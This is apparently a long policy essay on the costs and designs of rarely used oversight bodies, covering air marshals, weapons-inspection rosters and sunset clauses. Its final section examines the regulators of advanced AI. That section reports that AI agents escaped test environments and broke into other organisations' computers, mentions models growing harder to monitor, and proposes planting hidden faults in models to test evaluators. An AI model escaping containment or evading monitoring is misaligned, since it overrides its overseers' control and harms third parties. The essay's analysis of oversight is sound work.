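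In 2018 the Boston Globe revealed that the marshals were also watching about 35 selected passengers a day for signs such as fidgeting, under a programme called Quiet Skies. Mueller and Stewart (2018), in *The TSA has a new program that could spy on you*, called it a massive waste of money. A marshal who has to follow a nervous passenger can't cover another flight that might be in more danger, though the programme may have looked like a sensible use of officers who were flying anyway.

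### Insurance

Supporters of idle bodies often compare them to insurance. Suppose a house worth £300,000 has a one in 2,000 chance of burning down each year. The average loss is £150 a year, but the owner may sensibly pay £200 a year for a policy, because they can afford the extra £50 and losing the house would ruin them.

A government, by contrast, can spread a loss of £300 million over millions of taxpayers, who would barely notice it. Stewart and Mueller point out that governments therefore normally judge spending by its average result, as the White House's rules on cost-benefit analysis require. On that basis, a government has no reason to pay £200 million to avoid an average loss of £150 million. The insurance argument justifies paying extra only when the harm would be too large for a whole country to absorb, as with a major war or a severe epidemic.

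An insurance company has to pay when the house burns down, but an inspectorate may fail when it is needed. A cautious buyer would pay less than half the full price for a policy with only a 50% chance of paying out, because they could lose both the house and the premium. So anyone who defends an idle body as insurance has to show that it is reliable. This makes tests such as staged violations and unannounced calls more important, though people often use the insurance comparison to avoid questions about reliability.

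### Keeping the choice open

Option value, the value of being able to decide later when more is known, is a better argument in many cases. It applies when a body can be closed quickly but would take a long time to rebuild. UNMOVIC's inspectors needed much of three years to prepare for Iraq, even with their predecessor's files.

Suppose a government thinks a danger has a 20% chance of being serious, and expects to know within two years. Keeping the body until then costs £40 million. If the government closes it and the danger turns out to be serious, rebuilding will cost £100 million more than keeping it would have, and the gap in coverage will add £150 million in expected harm. Closing the body therefore has an expected cost of 20% of £250 million, or £50 million. This is more than the cost of keeping it, so the government should keep the body for now, even though it thinks the danger is probably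 not serious. Closing would be the better choice if the chance were below 16%.

This argument works only if the government will learn something by waiting. If nobody can say what evidence might arrive or when, the director can use the same argument again in two years, and the temporary cost becomes permanent. Defenders should name the study, treaty decision or other event that would settle whether to keep the body. They also have to show that keeping the whole body is the cheapest way to keep the choice open, since a smaller core of staff might preserve most of what is slow to rebuild.

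### When the imagined harm is enormous

The most serious objection to the break-even rule is that the director of any inspectorate can justify any budget by imagining a large enough harm. A body that costs £20 million a year breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of a £20 trillion catastrophe by one in a million. But nobody can observe whether the reduction is one in a million or one in a billion, and at one in a billion the body's work is worth only £20,000 a year.

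Mueller and Stewart argue in *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy* that officials should treat terrorism much like other hazards, and that letting fear overwhelm analysis is irresponsible and leads to deaths. That is good advice about exaggerated dangers, but some harms really are enormous, and a rule that excluded them would be unfair to the bodies that may matter most, possibly including some that oversee advanced AI. It would be better to include large harms in the analysis but make it harder for them to determine the result.

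Comparing the body with other ways to reduce the same harm is a fairly good way to judge whether its cost is justified, because the comparison doesn't depend on the size of the harm. Stewart and Mueller compared the marshals with a light barrier that the crew puts up in front of the cockpit whenever the door has to be opened during a flight, and with a programme that trains volunteer pilots to carry guns. The last column of the table shows the cost of each measure divided by its effect.

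| Measure | Yearly cost | Extra hijacking attempts stopped | Cost per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit barriers | $13.5 million | 5 points | $2.7 million |
| Armed pilots | $22 million | 2 points | $11 million |
| Air marshals | $1.2 billion | 1 point | $1.2 billion |

The barriers are better value than the marshals by the same factor whether a successful attack would cost $10 billion or $10 trillion. Somebody who thinks the harm is almost unlimited should want the government to pay for the barriers and the armed pilots first, and should especially object to spending on the marshals before then. But the comparison is fair only if the alternatives cover the same dangers, and the marshals might occasionally help with a bomb, which a cockpit barrier does nothing about.

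A comparison can show what to fund first but not how much to fund. A body can pass the break-even test as a whole and still be too large. Suppose the £20 million body has four teams that cost £5 million each. Against a £5 billion harm, the first team lowers the yearly probability of a violation by 0.25 percentage points, the second by 0.12, the third by 0.06 and the fourth by 0.02. Together they are worth £22.5 million, so the body passes. But the last two teams cost £10 million and are worth only £4 million, so the government should fund only the first two. It would miss this waste if it considered only whether to fund the whole body, as in Niskanen's example of the inspectorate that asks for nine exercises.

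Stewart and Mueller do this calculation for the marshals. They consider a plan that puts barriers on every airliner, doubles the budget for armed pilots and cuts the budget for marshals by three quarters. It would cost about $360 million a year and stop an extra 5.8% of attempts. Restoring the $900 million cut from the marshals' budget would raise this to 5.9%. That $900 million would be justified only if there were 18 attempts a year, each of which would otherwise do $50 billion of damage. So even people who oppose abolishing the marshals might accept having fewer of them.

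Sizing a body this way has limits. Half an inspection team may be useless, so the comparison has to be between sizes that could do the job. An exaggerated estimate of the harm can also still inflate the result. If the harm in the four-team example were put at £50 billion, even the fourth team would be valued at £10 million, twice its cost. The director would then have to show that the fourth team lowers the probability by 0.02 percentage points, and evidence for such a small effect will be hard to find.

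The remaining protection is to decide in advance what would count as failure. "No violations" is a poor criterion for success when a body guards against rare events, because a useless body would usually meet it. A better criterion is whether the body catches enough violations to deter them. In the earlier example, where the penalty is ten times the gain, the chance of a penalty must be above 10% to deter a violation. If evaluators stage 30 violations, a body that catches 10% of violations has only about a 4% chance of missing all 30. The government could therefore announce that if the body catches none, it will have a year to fix the problem and will lose its funding if it fails again. This test doesn't depend on the size of the harm either, so describing a worse disaster can't justify funding a body that catches nothing.

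Neither GAO, in its recommendation on the marshals, nor the department said what result would justify a smaller service, so four years of studies could satisfy them both without putting any posts at risk. Critics of idle bodies should also have to set a criterion in advance. If they want to close an inspectorate, for example, they should say before the tests how many staged violations it would have to catch to change their minds.

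## Which designs keep rarely used capacity affordable and ready?

A fully staffed inspectorate is the most expensive way to prepare for something that seldom happens. A government can instead keep a list of outside experts, borrow people from a busier organisation, create a team only when it needs one, or keep a body's legal powers in force without any staff. It can also put an expiry date on any of these. The ratings below are rough because each design has only one or two well-documented cases.

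| Design | Cost while idle | Time to start | Independence | Is the threat believable? | Risk of drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roster | Low | Days on paper, months in practice | High if nobody can veto a case, lower if a few donors pay | Moderately | Low for the experts, higher for the office that runs the list |
| Shared staff | Low, since routine work pays the salaries | Days to weeks | Same as the parent organisation | Yes, because people see the staff at work | High, because routine work can displace the emergency task |
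| Ad hoc team | None | Weeks to a year or more | Depends on who votes to create and renew it | Barely, before the event | Low, apart from pressure to produce a finding |
| Legal existence only | Almost none | Years | Rarely tested | No | Low, though ceremony may continue |
| Standing body with an expiry date | High | Days to weeks | Weakest just before renewal | Yes, until expiry approaches | Lower, if the reviewers test it |

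### A list of 649 experts

There is no inspectorate for biological weapons. A government that suspects an attack with a disease or toxin can ask the UN Secretary-General to investigate, under a mechanism that the General Assembly established in 1987. Jakob, Kloth and Mergler (2024), in *Investigation of Alleged Use of Biological Weapons*, call it the only international mechanism available for the purpose. It covers chemical weapons too, but the OPCW now investigates most of those cases, as UNODA's *Secretary-General’s Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons* explains. (UNODA is the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, which looks after the mechanism.)

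The mechanism is meant to act quickly, with the Secretary-General deciding on a request within 24 hours and sending a team within 48 hours of that decision. The Security Council has no formal role, so none of its permanent members can veto an investigation. The investigators come from a roster of people nominated by governments. In July 2026 the roster listed 649 experts for field missions, 139 consultants and 102 laboratories, according to UNODA's *The Secretary-General’s Mechanism* (2026).

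Apart from inquiries in Iran that were already under way in 1987, Secretaries-General have used the mechanism only three times, and never to investigate a biological attack. Two of the cases were in 1992. In one, Azerbaijan claimed that Armenia had used chemical weapons, and Armenia asked for an investigation to refute the claim. The team found no evidence that anyone had used them. The mechanism was not used again until 2013, when the Syrian government, France, Britain and the United States all asked for investigations in Syria.

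The team took five months to reach Damascus, mainly because the UN and the Syrian government disagreed about which sites it could visit. It arrived on 18 August 2013, three days before rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in the suburb of Ghouta. Because the investigators were already nearby, they were able to take samples there within a week, and they reported in mid-September. They confirmed chemical weapons in four of the seven alleged attacks they examined in Syria.

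This was a success, but it is weak evidence that a roster works. As Bertha notes, the team consisted of experts from the OPCW and the World Health Organization. Both organisations have permanent staff, and the OPCW trains inspectors for this kind of work. For a biological attack, the UN would have no such inspectorate to borrow from and would have to rely much more on the experts on its roster.

Few of those people have had much training. In July 2026 the UN ran a basic course in Johannesburg for 16 experts, the seventh since 2022. If all seven were that size, about 112 people have taken one, equal to 17% of the present roster. At that pace, training everyone else would take more than twenty years, and many would leave in the meantime.

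A mission needs perhaps one or two dozen investigators, so a hundred trained people could be enough if they have the right skills. The total of 649 is a poor measure of readiness, and an idle body may be tempted to increase activity counts like this one. UNODA has at least begun asking members to update their qualifications so that it can see which specialists are missing.

The people on the list are also not used to working with one another, which concerned the former investigators and planners whose views appear in the Stimson Center's *Report of a Workshop on Preparing for Biological Weapons Investigations* (2026). The organisers of a 2014 exercise in Germany tried sending small national teams whose members already knew each other, but concluded that this wasn't feasible. In a second exercise, completed in 2022, the head of mission formed teams from whoever had been selected. UNODA planned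 a pilot simulation in Brindisi, Italy, for the week of 30 November 2026.

### Should the roster have a permanent core?

The obvious improvement is to employ a few of the experts full-time. *A Counter-Bioterrorism Strategy for the new UN Secretary-General* (Rosenberg, 2007) proposed a unit of three biologists or biotechnologists with different backgrounds, reporting directly to the Secretary-General. They would train the experts on the roster, judge allegations as they came in and follow developments in biotechnology. They could also look after UNMOVIC's archives and recruit from its old roster.

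She put the cost of this unit at about $899,000 a year, plus $378,000 for training 15 roster members at a time and certifying laboratories. A one-week inspection with eight people would add about $171,000. These figures are probably too low even for 2007, because she left the UN's overheads blank and assumed that governments would donate medical care and decontamination in the field.

The mechanism has had three new cases in 39 years, or one every 13 years. At that rate, Rosenberg's unit and training programme would cost about $17 million per investigation, roughly a hundred times the cost of the week in the field. That would be very good value if an investigation stopped a false accusation from starting a war, but poor value if everybody ignored its report.

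The UN now has about as many staff as Rosenberg wanted. According to the Stimson Center, its regular budget pays for one part-time post and donors fund three more people. But she wanted technical experts, and most of the team are titled political affairs officers. Their funding is also insecure, because the loss of one donor could stop much of the training. In March 2026 Britain alone gave $847,500, about two-thirds of Rosenberg's yearly total before allowing for inflation.

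Relying on donors also makes it easier for an accused state to call the mechanism's findings biased, however good the science is. In late 2024, 250 of the 637 field experts came from the UN's group of Western European and similar states, and 47 came from Latin America and the Caribbean. Most of the governments that UNODA thanked for their support in July 2026 were also Western.

Paying for everything from the UN's regular budget would help with this but would give the mechanism's opponents more influence over it. Jakob and colleagues describe a 2020 Russian draft resolution that would have required states to handle any allegation of a biological attack within the Biological Weapons Convention. Investigations under that treaty go through the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. The draft lost by 67 votes to 31, with 63 abstentions. In 2021 and 2022 Russia asked only for a review of the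 mechanism's rules, which date from 1989, and lost again. Reviewing rules that old is reasonable, but after the first draft many governments had good reason to distrust the request.

Another way to justify permanent staff is to give them more cases. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, has proposed a team that would investigate serious outbreaks of unknown origin without first needing evidence of an attack. The lower threshold should give the team more practice. It might also make requests for an investigation less hostile, since asking where a disease came from doesn't require accusing anybody.

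### Reservists for an unknown emergency

*Case for emergency response teams* (Kulveit and technicalities, 2022; the second name is a pseudonym) proposed a similar design for a reserve of researchers and managers who could help in a disaster such as a pandemic. The reserve would have advised governments and published research rather than inspected anyone, but it faced the same difficulty of keeping good people available for years without an emergency.

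Their experience came from a volunteer group that produced forecasts and research during the Covid-19 pandemic. The group was often short of project managers, and they thought it would have done much better if its members had trained together beforehand. They considered paying a team to stay on standby, but worried that the people they most wanted would give up too much by being "benched".

That worry seems right for researchers, who can usually find interesting work elsewhere. It may apply less to jobs where waiting is normal, such as firefighting.

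They called their alternative ALERT, the Active Long-termist Emergency Response Team. It would have 30 to 50 reservists with other jobs, each at least 90% likely to be able to switch to emergency work at two days' notice. The reservists would train together for one or two weeks a year. A legal entity would stay dormant but have money in the bank to hire people at once, and a small permanent staff would watch for emergencies.

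With 40 such reservists, 36 would turn up on average. But if each of five essential skills depends on a single person, the chance that all five people come is 59%, the same as for the five parts of readiness. With two people for each skill, the chance that every skill is covered rises to 95%. These figures assume that absences are unrelated, but on any roster one event can keep many people away at once. A pandemic would keep many doctors and epidemiologists at their own hospitals and laboratories, and a war could stop everyone in one region from travelling.

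ALERT didn't last in its original form. According to the forecaster Nuño Sempere, several people took up the idea and each gave up. He then raised money on the funding site Manifund to restart it. He thought the idea needed execution more than further theory, and that earlier organisers had wasted effort seeking a large budget first. His version, Sentinel, has a team of forecasters who look for signs of catastrophe and a reserve of people who could respond.

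Sempere said in an early progress report that Sentinel's forecasters were doing very well and its responders less so. He was much more confident in Sentinel's ability to detect a Chinese invasion of Taiwan days or weeks ahead than in its ability to do anything about it. This is one founder's opinion of a young organisation, but the difference makes sense because the forecasters analysed news and published minutes every week, while the responders had had one trial run, during Iran's attacks on Israel.

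### Inspectors with another job

The OPCW keeps its emergency inspectors occupied with routine work. It has about 100 inspectors, who mostly visit declared chemical plants. If a member says it has been attacked with chemical weapons and asks for help, the Director-General must send investigators within 24 hours. As Bertha reports, no member had used that procedure by 2021, but the OPCW still had trained staff to lend to the UN in 2013. According to Scoop's *Syria Signals Renewed Cooperation On Chemical Weapons Destruction*, OPCW teams visited 19 sites in Syria after the Assad government fell, including 15 that the old government had never declared, and collected more than 6,000 documents.

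Routine work already pays for salaries, offices and laboratories, so emergency readiness adds only the cost of extra training and equipment. The threat is also easier to believe because governments regularly meet the people who would carry it out.

The danger is that managers plan around the routine work, which has a schedule and a yearly target. Suppose an inspectorate of 100 people could visit 200 plants a year, but keeps 12 people free for emergencies and so visits about 176. In a year without an emergency, the 24 missing visits look like waste, and a manager will be tempted to put the 12 back on the schedule. An inspectorate that uses the same staff for routine and emergency work should therefore keep a fixed minimum on call, for the same reason that a patrol needs a fixed minimum rate of inspection.

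Routine work also maintains only the skills it uses. For most of the OPCW's history, its inspectors watched governments destroy declared chemical weapons, so they became familiar with shells and nerve agents. The last declared stockpile was gone by July 2023. Visits to commercial plants give inspectors practice in sampling and reading production records, but little in handling old munitions or searching a site whose owner is hiding something. The OPCW also generally limits its staff to seven years' service, so most of the inspectors who watched the destruction will have left by about 2030. Unless it pays for drills with real munitions, it could have a full team of inspectors with too little experience of chemical weapons to investigate them.

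### Teams created after the attacks

The investigations in Syria after 2013 show how widely the starting time of an ad hoc team can vary.

- The Fact-Finding Mission started within weeks. Reports of chlorine attacks came in April 2014, and the first team deployed in May.
- The Joint Investigative Mechanism of the UN and the OPCW, which named those responsible, took about three months. The Security Council created it in August 2015, and it was fully operational that November. It first blamed anyone in August 2016.
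- The Investigation and Identification Team, its successor at the OPCW, took about a year. Member states voted for it in June 2018, and its first report came out in April 2020, on attacks from March 2017.

The Fact-Finding Mission was fast because the OPCW already had the inspectors, laboratories and travel arrangements, and because, with Syria's consent, the Director-General could act on his general authority without a vote. Even so, after reaching Syria to investigate the April 2018 attack in Douma, the mission couldn't enter the city for almost a week. The other two bodies took much longer because they needed votes and investigators with different skills.

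Needing votes to keep operating also made these bodies vulnerable. In 2017 the Joint Investigative Mechanism blamed Syria for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Sheikhoun, and Russia's veto ended its mandate soon afterwards. For about a year and a half, no international team had both the job of naming those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria and the staff to do it. The Douma attack came during that gap, and the OPCW didn't formally blame the Syrian air force for it until January 2023.

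A team formed only after an attack can still establish a great deal about what happened, but it can hardly deter the first attack. It might deter later ones, although attacks continued in Syria after the Fact-Finding Mission began its work.

### Bodies that exist only in law

Some governments keep only a body's legal basis, in the hope of saving time later. The UN Trusteeship Council has existed this way since 1994, when it had no territories left to supervise. Its five members are now the permanent members of the Security Council. World leaders agreed in 2005 that the Trusteeship Council should be removed from the UN Charter, but no amendment has followed.

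Preserving an inactive body's legal status saves time only if its existing powers fit the new problem. Secretary-General António Guterres suggested in 2021 that the UN Trusteeship Council could speak for future generations, but its powers cover only trust territories. The Charter also forbids trusteeship over UN members, so the Council couldn't help govern a member state that had collapsed. Either job would require amending the Charter.

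The Administrative Conference of the United States came closer to a useful pause. This small agency studies how federal agencies make rules and decide cases, and recommends improvements. Congress stopped funding it in 1995 but left the 1964 law that created it in force. In 2004 two Supreme Court justices, Stephen Breyer and Antonin Scalia, who had once chaired the agency, spoke in favour of reviving it. Congress authorised new spending that year but provided no money until 2009, and the agency started work again in 2010, once it had a chairman.

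The surviving law did help, because supporters had to argue only about money, not about what the agency should do. But by then its staff had been gone for nearly fifteen years, and restarting it took about six years after Congress had agreed in principle. The delay did little obvious harm because the agency's advice can usually wait, but a delay that long would be hopeless for an accident investigator.

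The dormant entity in the ALERT proposal is a better version of the same idea because it has money in the bank and managers on call. A government could do something similar by passing a law that names who will appoint the investigators, gives them powers and releases a fixed sum when a defined event occurs. No vote would be needed after the event, but the team would still have to learn to work together.

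### A date for closing

A sunset clause ends a body on a set date unless somebody renews it. Texas has applied one to most of its state agencies since 1977. A commission made up mainly of legislators reviews each agency, usually every 12 years, and the agency closes unless the legislature passes a law to continue it. By the commission's count, the state has abolished about 40 agencies outright and roughly 50 others whose work was partly moved elsewhere. Most agencies survive, often with changes the commission recommended.

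A scheduled review is especially useful for an idle body because it requires someone to examine it. A body with no cases produces no scandals and few complaints, so it can easily go unexamined for decades. The review date also gives evaluators a deadline for staged violations and unannounced calls, and gives the body a reason to prepare for them.

The main objection to a renewal deadline is that it gives bargaining power to anyone who can block the renewal. In 2017 the Texas legislature ended its regular session without renewing the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors, or four other agencies. Hardly anyone wanted to stop licensing doctors, but the lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, held back the renewal to force a special session on laws he wanted about property taxes and which public toilets transgender people could use. He got the session, and the legislature renewed the agencies,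 but the toilet bill failed.

A medical board can survive having its renewal used as political leverage because doctors and patients would notice at once if it closed. An idle inspectorate lacks that protection, and its opponents may include the people it is meant to inspect. This happened with the Joint Investigative Mechanism, whose mandate ended when a single veto blocked its renewal.

Frequent renewal votes make an oversight body more likely to be closed. If it has a 95% chance of surviving each vote, it has only a 54% chance of surviving twelve yearly votes, compared with 95% if there is one vote in twelve years. A long interval also gives it time to build up a trained team, though a useless body would then waste money for longer.

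The default outcome when nobody can agree matters as much as the interval between reviews. Automatic expiry suits a body that may become too aggressive and that politicians would be afraid to abolish, as with the independent counsel law. If powerful people want the body gone, it is safer to require a review and a public vote but let the body continue unless a majority votes to close it. This default makes a useless body harder to close, so the reviewers should publish their test results before the vote.

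### Matching the design to the danger

Speed should come first, because a design isn't really cheaper if its investigators arrive too late. If evidence disappears or harm spreads within days, investigators must already have jobs, equipment and permission to travel. When related routine work exists, as it does for chemical weapons, sharing staff with it is usually the best way to keep investigators ready. A small country that has an air crash once a decade could instead arrange in advance to borrow investigators from a larger neighbour.

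Biological attacks are a harder case because they are very rare and no inspectorate does similar work every week. A roster seems right for them, but with a small paid core and regular exercises for a trained group much smaller than the present list. The Secretary-General's freedom to act without the Security Council is worth protecting even if it makes the system somewhat less efficient, because many of the states most likely to be accused have a seat on the Council or an ally with one.

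The rarity of events matters more if investigators can wait. Suppose a paid core costs $1.3 million a year, and starting without one delays the investigation enough to cause $10 million of extra harm. The core is worth keeping if an event is likely at least once every eight years or so. If events are rarer, it is cheaper to create a team when one occurs, provided somebody will be able to do so.

That last condition often fails when the accused has powerful friends. A flood inquiry can usually wait for a vote because few people want to stop it, but an inquiry into a government's own conduct may never get one, even if the evidence would survive for years. The appointment rules, powers and money for such inquiries should be in place before anyone knows who the accused will be, though the investigators can be appointed later.

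## Does the case hold for the bodies that oversee advanced AI?

The bodies that oversee advanced AI had plenty to investigate in 2026. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, disclosed that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' computers. A lack of incidents therefore cannot explain a short list of cases. Yet in early December the European Union was still asking questions about these incidents, and the British and American government evaluators have no power to punish anyone.

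### A European office with real powers

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which other companies build into many products. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

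These powers resemble Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid of escalating sanctions. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Office starts with a request for information. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model, then require the developer to fix any problem and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

So far the Office has only requested information. It sent its first formal requests in late August, on the 29th according to Mondaq and on the 24th according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked the most advanced developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a summary of their training data. By 6 October the EU had sent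 over 30 requests, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* Most therefore seem to have been about copyright and transparency, so the total is weak evidence of how closely the Office is watching dangerous models.

ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents on 6 November. A month later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

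Critics think this is too slow. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, called enforcement "not on the level" he would like. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, says the rules are "fully fit for purpose".

The complaint about speed is only partly fair. The best-known break-in happened in July, before the Office could enforce anything, and a formal case within five months of gaining its powers would be fairly quick for a regulator. The shortage of staff is more worrying. An estimated 35 to 40 of the Office's 125 to 145 staff work on the most advanced models. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* (roughly, "The EU becomes the world's AI police") says the work will probably take more than 150 people, and attributes slow recruitment largely to rigid EU pay scales.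 If one serious investigation took six people half a year, six investigations at once would occupy the whole team and leave nobody to evaluate new models.

### Two evaluators that cannot punish anyone

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) isn't idle. A Bloomberg columnist, writing in Mint, puts its budget at about £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. But AISI works through voluntary agreements and has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model or delay one.

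Its American counterpart also tests models, but with much less effect. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until recently, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its regular budget is $10 million a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes how the center lost influence during 2026. In April the White House removed its new director after four days. The center was only peripherally involved when the government later imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models and delayed one of OpenAI's. In June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments.

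The US center for AI safety still had no permanent head by November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Two former officials told the AP that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that officials there will soften findings to suit the industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money.

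The second group could be right about influence, because the White House has shown that it can block a model. But a finding that only the White House sees can't embarrass a developer in front of its customers or reassure other governments. CAISSI is a mild example of an oversight body that has been disabled. It has work to do, but outsiders can't see the results.

### California's first year and New York's start

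California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and mainly produces information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the approach its title refers to, in which developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check the claims. SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. New York's similar law starts on 1 January 2027 and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

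California has made more progress on trust than on verification. Ziosi and colleagues say the state will have to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. People who can do this work are scarce, as the careers of the report's writers and advisers suggest. Three have since moved, one to California's Office of Emergency Services, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI.

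A high reporting threshold could also mean that an office receives few reports while problems build up. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the Californian and European rules by Gomez and others, who found no duty to report near misses and no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report. Near misses are a large part of what aviation safety investigators learn from.

| Body | Can it demand access to a model? | Largest penalty | Position in early December 2026 |
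|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Questions to developers, with formal cases reportedly planned |
| AISI (UK) | No | None | Tests new models by agreement |
| CAISSI (US) | No | None | Tests models but doesn't publish |
| California | No, but developers must report serious incidents | $1 million per violation | End of the law's first year |
| New York | No, but developers will have to report serious incidents | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Law starts on 1 January 2027 |

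### Would a developer expect to be caught?

A threat deters a violation when the gain from it is smaller than the penalty multiplied by d × r × s, where d is the chance that somebody notices the violation, r is the chance that somebody invokes the body, and s is the chance that the body proves its case. The AI Office has by far the largest penalty of the bodies in the table, so it is the best one to try the calculation on.

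*Who would notice?* The developer would usually notice first, if anyone did. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon that developers had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture. ECO reports that she also said companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. So d, the chance of detection, is probably fairly high for break-ins, where the victim can complain, and low for skipped safety tests.

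An AI Office case is easier to start than a challenge inspection, because the Office can open one itself and no government has to accuse another. Companies that build products on a model have a legal right to complain about its developer, according to Mondaq. Mätzler adds that the Office has launched a complaint tool and a whistleblower channel. Employees seem a more promising source of complaints than these companies, which may not want to quarrel with a supplier they depend on.

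The weak point is the Commission's willingness to act. One EU official admitted to AFP, in a report carried by The New Indian Express, that the bloc may hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on American technology. President Trump has already accused the EU of using its technology laws to target US companies. The Commission therefore has some of the same reasons to hold back as a government considering a challenge inspection.

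*Could the Office prove its case?* *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers the incidents. The law has exemptions for research, and the agents escaped during tests. Four members of the European Parliament say the current rules don't apply to research, testing or development, but Regnier says the Commission can enforce them from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Bloomberg's sources describe a narrower argument, that a developer whose agents escape may have failed to assess the risks of its internal research. That seems reasonable, but the courts haven't ruled on it, and until they do, a developer's lawyers can put *s* well below one.

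Suppose a developer has yearly sales of €40 billion, which makes the maximum fine €1.2 billion. If d and r are each 50% and s is 40%, the effective probability of a sanction is 10% and the expected fine is at most €120 million. That is enough to make the developer take a precaution that costs €20 million, but not to make it delay a launch for two weeks if the delay would permanently lose it a tenth of those weeks' sales, or about €150 million. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the present threat is better at getting developers to take inexpensive precautions than at getting them to delay launches.

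The American state penalties are too small to matter by themselves. A company with sales of $40 billion a year takes in $1 million in about 13 minutes. California's law has to work mainly by exposing violations. Exposure may be a serious threat now because OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company could lose far more than the fine if investors learned that it had broken its own published safety rules.

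The AI Office's strongest sanction, restricting a model in the EU, would cost a developer even more. But it would also hurt every European business that had built a product on the model, so the threat of a short-notice evaluation might be more believable.

### Incidents that nobody intended

Many of the incidents of 2026 were accidents from the developer's point of view, because nobody at the company decided to have an agent attack a stranger's servers. As with other accidents, the most a penalty could do is encourage better precautions.

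Suppose that isolating its test environments properly would cost the developer €30 million a year and lower the yearly chance of an escape from 10% to 4%. With an expected fine of €120 million for each escape, isolation saves the developer only €7.2 million a year. The same expected fine each year for poor isolation itself would make the €30 million well worth spending. (A developer has other reasons to avoid escapes, including its reputation and the damage to its own systems.)

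The AI Act allows for this, because it obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks whether or not an accident has happened. But someone has to check that they do. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which several civil society groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, such as how much computing power a developer used and how a model performed in tests. They also urge the Commission to use the full range of sanctions, up to fines and removal from the market.

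The authorities learn about many escapes only because the developer tells them, so a fine after every report would teach developers to keep quiet. If a reported incident costs a developer 5 in expected fines, and a concealed one has a 20% chance of being discovered, the penalty for concealment has to exceed 25 to make reporting the less expensive choice. The Commission could encourage reporting by making fines much smaller for developers that report promptly and fully. Its latest questions include how the companies have changed their safety practices since the incidents, which is at least as useful to know as who was at fault.

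### Staying ready when the tests expire

A set of tests for AI models can lose its value within months, whereas a seismometer stored for ten years will probably still detect an earthquake. For instance, once every new model passes a test of hacking skill, the test can't show whether the newest model is more dangerous than the last one. Suppose a set of tests stays useful for nine months and takes four months to write. An evaluator that stops work for a year will have no useful tests left and will need four more months before it can assess the latest model.

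This rules out some of the cheapest designs. The Administrative Conference of the United States could survive fifteen years without funding because its subject changed slowly. An AI evaluator that existed only in law would have to start again from nothing, probably during an emergency. Its methods, like its tests, would need constant work. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

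Access can disappear even faster than the tests do. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI's access returned after 17 days. If testers get two weeks with a model before its release, an interruption of that length is enough to make them miss the whole testing period.

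The EU had a similar experience after the American export controls, when it took months to test Mythos, one of the Anthropic models affected. An official conceded that this could happen again. A legal right of access, which the AI Office now has and AISI lacks, is better than relying on goodwill, but it may not help much if American law forbids the developer to comply. The European and British evaluators both depend on a government that could cut off their access, much as UNMOVIC depended on Iraq.

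The evaluators could check their own readiness several times a year, more often than a weapons inspectorate can, because their exercises would cost far less than one in a desert. A developer could train a model with a hidden fault, give it to AISI without describing the fault, and see whether the testers found it within two weeks. Some of the models should have no fault, to catch testers who report faults that aren't there.

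### Is regular evaluation the cure for idleness?

Regular evaluation solves many of the problems of an idle body. New models keep arriving, so the testers keep their skills, the tests stay current and developers get used to working with the testers. The institute can also recruit good people, who would be unlikely to leave well-paid company jobs to wait for an emergency. According to Transformer, the safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with recent models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. A body can defend its budget by citing faults it found that developers then had a chance to fix, so it doesn't have to rely on an absence of disasters.

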